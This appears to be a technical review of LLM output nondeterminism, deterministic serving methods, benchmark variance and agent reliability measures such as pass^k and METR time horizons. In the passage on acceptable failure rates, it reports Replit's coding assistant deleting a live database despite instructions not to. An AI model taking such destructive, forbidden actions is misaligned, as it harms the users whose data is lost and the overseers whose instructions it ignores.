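*LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, then verifies it and goes back if it finds a discrepancy. It runs this check only for users who need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (2026) instead fills up batches so that they always have the same shape. In a comparison by CoRun's developers, LLM-42 was competitive when few requests needed repeatable answers, but slower than CoRun when all of them did.

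*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the same guarantee with a faster method. A serving program has many routines for each operation and picks one according to the size of the batch. Two routines that calculate the same sum may round it differently, so the deterministic modes use one conservative routine per operation for every batch. But many of the fast routines are batch-invariant on their own, and only the choice between them depends on the batch, so Detent fixes that choice in advance. For the attention step of Llama-3.1-70B, only three of the 26 values that the selection program returns depended on the batch.

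| Method | Model and hardware | Cost compared with normal serving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 8 billion weights, one GPU | 1.62 times the total time |
| SGLang's mode, measured by LMSYS | 8 billion weights, one GPU | 1.34 times the total time, on average |
| SGLang's mode, measured by Xin and colleagues | 30 and 70 billion weights, four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per token |
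| Deterministic mode of vLLM, a similar program | 30 and 70 billion weights, four GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Detent | 30 and 70 billion weights, four GPUs | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

The upper and lower parts of the table aren't directly comparable. The upper rows give the time to finish a fixed set of texts, while the lower rows mostly give the delay on servers handling a stream of requests, with larger models spread over several GPUs. Detent's low figures depend on tuning it for the expected traffic, and it could take about four times as long with settings tuned for a different kind. An answer is only certain to repeat while the model, hardware, software version and Detent's fixed settings all stay the same.

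Developers also have a reason to use deterministic code when training models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, receives scores for them and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One program usually generates the answers and another recalculates their probabilities for training. Xin and colleagues reported that with standard settings, the two programs' probabilities matched exactly on only 1.0 to 47.7% of tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. Training ran smoothly when the two programs agreed exactly, and also when the researchers applied a standard statistical correction, so deterministic code isn't the only solution.

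Users of commercial services mostly have to accept the variation. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic". They add that hosted services do not currently guarantee repeatable output.

### Which tokens are at risk

In January 2026, Fu, Martínez and colleagues reported in *Beyond Reproducibility* that they had run ten exam questions 50 times each, in batches with other questions chosen at random. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step, and compared runs only up to the point where the texts first differed.

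About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5 points. The large movements were concentrated among tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention, and rounding changes the gap between their scores by a small amount $\delta$, the probability $p$ of the first changes by approximately

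$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points but a probability of 99% by only 0.1 percentage points. The measurements fit this account, because the scores themselves varied by about the same amount regardless of the token's probability.

The effect was similar in size across models from four companies and four types of chip, and it did not depend on model size between 270 million and 12 billion weights. It grew as the batch size rose from 2 to 16. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models have less stable benchmark scores because they write longer answers or more often give competing tokens nearly equal probabilities, not because rounding affects them more. They suggest that a single run could therefore be enough to estimate how unstable a model's output will be. They ran every model on a single GPU, so systems spread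 over many GPUs could behave differently.

They also argue that these shifts have a substantial effect on text at temperatures above zero. This seems overstated for ordinary use. If a token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, the program will choose it slightly more often, but at that temperature two runs would pick different tokens about half the time anyway. The shift matters more to someone who has fixed the seed and expects the same text. At temperature zero, a shift of 5 points can change which token is chosen only when the top candidates are nearly tied, so it can't displace a token with a probability of 80%.

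### Measuring drift

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) reports measurements from January 2026 that compare this variation with other kinds. Nicholson gave two small models everyday prompts, such as a request for gardening advice, and ran each prompt 20 or 30 times. The table shows the number of different responses divided by the number of runs.

| Model | Temperature 0, same prompt | Temperature 0, reworded prompt | Temperature 0.7, same prompt |
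| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

A perfectly repeatable model would score 0.03 to 0.05 here, because it would produce one distinct text in 20 or 30 runs. The scores in the first column correspond to roughly five to seven different texts per prompt for GPT-4o-mini, and two or three for Llama. A few of those texts may account for nearly all the runs, so GPT-4o-mini's score does not mean that it deviates in 24% of them. The texts were also similar, with an average word overlap of 0.89 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.97 for Llama, where 1 means that two texts use the same set of words.

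Llama's result is a little surprising because the model ran alone on one GPU with a batch size of 1 and a fixed seed, so changes in server load can't explain the extra texts. Reuse of stored results from earlier runs might explain them, but Nicholson did not test for causes. The study covered two small models and compared only wording, so its exact rates are less reliable than its general conclusion that temperature and rewording matter more than rounding.

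### When the variation matters

A model can answer a repeated question differently without much change in its average score. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the server load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 arithmetic problems (2.5%). The total score could have moved by at most 2.5 percentage points, and probably moved by less because some changes would cancel out. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), outputs at temperature zero differed in about 1 to 7% of cases when compared character by character. A language model judged more than 99% of the outputs equivalent, and the paper calls the effect insignificant.

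A difference in wording can still cause trouble when another program has to read the text. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that not every call to a model has to be repeatable, as long as the surrounding process keeps the variation out of its official results. For example, a company could let a model word the explanation of a refund freely while an ordinary program calculates the amount.

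For benchmarks, temperature zero can even be a poor choice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers $n$ questions $K$ times each, the variance of its average score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

where $x$ is the model's chance of getting a question right and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Asking each question more often reduces the second term but not the first.

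Suppose the questions are true or false, and the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it considers more probable, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. The variation between repeated answers disappears, but $\text{Var}(x)$ triples to 1/4. For a test of 1,000 questions, the standard errors are:

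| Method | Standard error of the score |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature 1, one answer per question | 1.6 points |
| Temperature 1, four answers per question | 1.1 points |
| Temperature 1, using the exact probability of the right answer | 0.9 points |
| Temperature 0, any number of answers | 1.6 points |

In this example, temperature zero is no worse than asking once at temperature 1, but asking again no longer improves the estimate. Temperature zero can also bias the score. If the chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1 across questions, the model averages 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Testing at temperature zero still makes sense if the model will be used at that setting.

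A model can also make the same mistake every time it is asked. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 three times to write 258 small test cases for rules such as "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 has no temperature setting, so the runs included ordinary random sampling, yet about 96% of the test cases were valid each time. In all three runs, the model took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, when the rule meant professors who teach a course together. As a result, all nine examples that were supposed to break the rule were wrong. Many of the researchers' students had misread the rule in the same way.

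Variation can be useful to someone who doesn't know the right answer. If a model gives one date a probability of 55% and another 45%, asking several times at temperature 1 will probably produce both dates, which shows that the answer is uncertain. Semantic entropy detects some false statements this way. With deterministic code at temperature zero, the user would get the first date every time.

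## From 2024: AI agents that succeed on one run and fail on the next

An agent carries out a task in many steps, and each step depends on text that a language model wrote earlier. A different token may change only the wording of a chatbot's answer, but it can cause an agent to send a refund to the wrong customer. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly run agents on the same task several times and measured how often all the runs succeed.

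### How small errors add up

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a task of 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, it could make no more than about one error in 950 steps.

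This calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. If the agent repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the agent completes about 90% of the tasks. Many deviations are also harmless, such as looking up two records in a different order. But the calculation can overestimate the success rate if one mistake makes the next more likely. The models that Laban and Hayashi tested, for example, kept relying on an early wrong solution.

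Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents recover from faults in their tools, such as timeouts and error responses, which they injected with a probability of 20%. Most models did almost as well with the faults as without them. If every tool call failed at that rate and no agent could recover, a task with ten calls would succeed at most 11% of the time. Unlike most tool faults, however, an agent's own mistakes usually don't produce an error message.

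### Documents edited twenty times

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured what happens when models are not prompted to correct their errors. They gave 19 models documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music, and asked for pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. Each edit ran in a new session, so the model could not go back to the original to recover what it had lost.

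A program broke each document into meaningful parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and scored the match with the original from 0 to 100. The main test used ten pairs of edits, 20 in all. The fourth column below shows what the score would have been if every pair had lowered it by the same proportion as the first. A critical failure is a loss of at least 10 points in one pair.

| Model | Score after one pair | Score after ten pairs | Ten pairs, by simple compounding | Workflows with a critical failure |
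| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39.4 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41.1 | 71.5% |

The damage accumulated more slowly than simple compounding predicts. One likely reason is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits available, so the test repeated some of them, and content that has survived an edit once will probably survive it again. But the damage never stopped, and when the test was extended to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60.

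A short test can also be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one pair, but nearly 16 points apart after ten.

Critical failures caused most of the loss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they accounted for 86% of it, or roughly 43 points in each workflow that had one. Smaller errors removed less than 3 points per workflow on average. The average score of 81 therefore combines nearly intact documents with badly damaged ones. Because the workflows used different documents, these figures don't show whether a second attempt at the same workflow would have gone better.

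Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly left it in place but changed it, which is probably harder for a user to spot. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average, although the agent program was basic. Scores were also lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9 on those of about 10,000. In a small test with pictures, the best image model scored only 30.4 after 20 edits.

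Computer code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python files almost perfectly. In Microsoft Research's follow-up post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the researchers described the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking and said commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying each step. This is fair, since few people would order 20 major edits without looking at the result. The scores also depend on how the program weighs each part of a document, so a score of 75 does not mean a quarter of the words are wrong.

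*DocOps* (2026) tested agents on 210 tasks that involve editing ordinary office-style files. It found that agents performed substantially worse when a task required them to track more changes and preserve the file's structure.

### Success on every run

In 2024, Yao and colleagues chose pass^k for τ-bench, the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, because a customer gets only one run. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, suits work that automatic tests can check.

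Both have to be estimated from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs of a task succeed, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the final score is the average over tasks. The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, for example, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 36%.

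The simpler method of raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ overestimates, on average, the chance that $k$ runs all succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a researcher runs it twice. The true chance that both runs succeed is 25%. The observed success rate will be 100% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 0% a quarter of the time, so its square averages 37.5%. The formula gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%.

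In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o, one of the best models then available, had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks. A second language model played the customer, and its messages also varied between runs, so some of the failures may have come from harder conversations. Real customers would cause this difficulty too.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to measure consistency separately from ability. System A from the first section, which always solves the same eight of ten tasks, scores 1. System B, which solves every task 80% of the time, scores $0.8^3/0.8 = 0.64$. The score still depends partly on ability, though, since an agent that solved every task half the time would score only 0.25. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds tests with changed inputs and faulty tools, because pass^k covers only repeated runs under the same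 conditions.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions, drawing on engineering standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate has never been enough.

| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Repeated runs under the same conditions | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
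| Robustness | Success when conditions change | Faulty tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches success | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | Broken rules and their consequences | Compliance, severity of harm |

Outcome consistency, the measure from the first section, is $(2p - 1)^2$ for a task with success rate $p$, averaged over all tasks. A success rate of 0.8 gives $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and a rate of 0.5 gives 0. The version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, corrects an earlier draft's calculation of this measure, so the draft's consistency figures are out of date.

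The corrected measure still overstates consistency on average when there are only five runs. An agent with a true success rate of 0.8 will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck and score 1. Its expected score is therefore 0.49, higher than the 0.36 that corresponds to its true success rate. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the expected score is 0.20 instead of 0. Real consistency is probably lower than the published scores.

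Two runs can also reach the same outcome by different routes. Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the policy and issues a refund, then on the next run checks the policy first. It scores 1 for types of action because both runs used the same types. The score for the order of actions depends on how many changes would turn one list into the other. Here two of the three positions differ, so the score is 1/3. The resource measure is based on how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs.

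Discrimination is the chance that a successful task received higher confidence than a failed one. The Brier score, which combines discrimination with calibration, is 1 minus the average of $(c - y)^2$ over all tasks, where $c$ is the agent's confidence and $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose two agents each solve 70% of their tasks. One always states 70% confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.79. The other states 95% when it has succeeded and 30% when it has failed. It scores 0.97, and a user can tell from its stated confidence which results to check.

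The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, so an agent that commits a severe violation in 2% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits a minor violation in 8%. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions to get the overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

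### Two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and calculations, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where possible. The researchers also tested the agents with five paraphrases of each instruction, with faulty tools and with changed data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

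Agents' accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but their overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents have fewer ways to go wrong in τ-bench's airline database than on the open web, which they search for GAIA.

Consistency was weak throughout. Agents often failed to repeat a success, and across runs they were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a model too weak to solve a task fails every time and so gets a perfect score for consistency on it.

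Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent can therefore estimate its overall success rate well without knowing which tasks it has failed. Models varied widely in how sensitive they were to paraphrases, and sensitivity was greater on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

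The overall score rose only slightly, partly because of how it is calculated. Most models already scored close to 1 on tests with faulty tools and changed formats, which make up two-thirds of the robustness score, so there was little room for improvement. Safety improved, but the overall score excludes it. The evidence that consistency is weak is therefore stronger than the evidence that overall reliability has stalled.

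The study has other limits. With only 26 airline tasks, each task counts for almost 4 percentage points. Each benchmark used only one agent program, and a different one might change the results. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, although it is older than most of the models it judged. Rabanser and colleagues add that developers may need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy, in which case agents in real use would be less consistent than the ones tested. None of the tested models is among the strongest of autumn 2026.

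### Whether better models make reliability redundant

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that better models will solve the problem by themselves, since a model that always succeeds is consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder tests as models improve.

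Both sides are right, but at different levels of accuracy. An agent that averages 80% can have a pass^5 anywhere from 33% to 80%, while at an average of 99% the range is only 95% to 99%. The argument about harder tests is weaker, because a company that uses an agent for one fixed job does not make the job harder each year. Better models may eventually make the separate measurements unnecessary for that job. But a company that runs thousands of tasks a day would still care a lot whether the remaining 1% of failures were predictable.

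The acceptable failure rate also depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reads its code, but not to a company that lets it issue refunds unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They argue, with the benefit of hindsight, that their measures could have revealed this weakness before release.

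### Systematic and random errors

Repeating a task also makes it possible to split an agent's errors into a systematic part and a random part. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call these bias and variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, so its error-incoherence is 0, while a model that picks a different answer each time has a lot of variance and a higher value.

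For a test that a model passes with probability $p$, the average squared error is $1-p$, and it splits into

$$1 - p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

System A always fails the same two tasks and makes no other errors, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. System B has an error of 0.2 on every task, of which $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ is variance, so its error-incoherence is $0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8$.

For a single task, the random share equals the success rate. A model that improves from 20% to 80% on a task therefore becomes more "incoherent" by this measure, even though it fails much less often. A high value describes the remaining failures and doesn't mean the model is worse.

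Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random.

Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer half had a much higher random share, although accuracy was similar in both, so difficulty can't explain the whole effect. But long reasoning may result from a run going wrong rather than cause it.

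Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion weights, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Combining several answers and allowing more reasoning both reduced the random share of errors.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a large extrapolation from models released by 2025 and tasks that mostly have known answers. It also concerns the proportion of failures that are random, and the systematic ones could be more harmful even if they are a minority.

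The distinction is more immediately useful for choosing a remedy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, the majority answer from five independent runs is right 94% of the time. If it always gives the wrong answer, voting doesn't help. Voting is harder to apply to an agent, because five runs that each issue a refund would pay the customer five times. The agent would have to try out its plans in a copy of the database first.

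### The gap between 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% success.

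Both figures come from one curve. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the time people need. In one form, this is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h_{50}$ and $h_{80}$ are the two horizons, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

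In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If the model had failed at a constant rate per minute of work, as in the simple compounding calculation, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. METR's curve of success rate against task length was much flatter, so the model failed some short tasks and completed some very long ones. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, though this extrapolation depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape.

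A time horizon doesn't measure consistency between runs. A model that completes 80% of tasks of a certain length may always solve the same four out of five tasks, like System A, or solve each task in four out of five runs, like System B. Both systems would have the same time horizon.

METR warns that the figures are uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was hard to set because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, and METR again cautioned that the measurements were noisy (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

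METR also lists ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes the list at length in *Against the METR graph*. Every task can be scored automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and very few tasks punish mistakes. The last difference matters most for reliability, because an agent that can undo an error and try again will look better than it would in a job where errors are final. A model that can complete longer software tasks has clearly improved at something, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Still, the horizon is a poor guide to unsupervised work.

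The original measurements used only software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and noted that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task and that much of the data was less robust.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and success falls with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be under 4 hours. It could be considerably longer if success now falls more steeply.

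The update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies are less impressive. The length of the research tasks that models at OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Using real tasks is a clear advantage over a benchmark, but employees may give harder work to better models, which would hold down the measured horizon even if the models were improving quickly.
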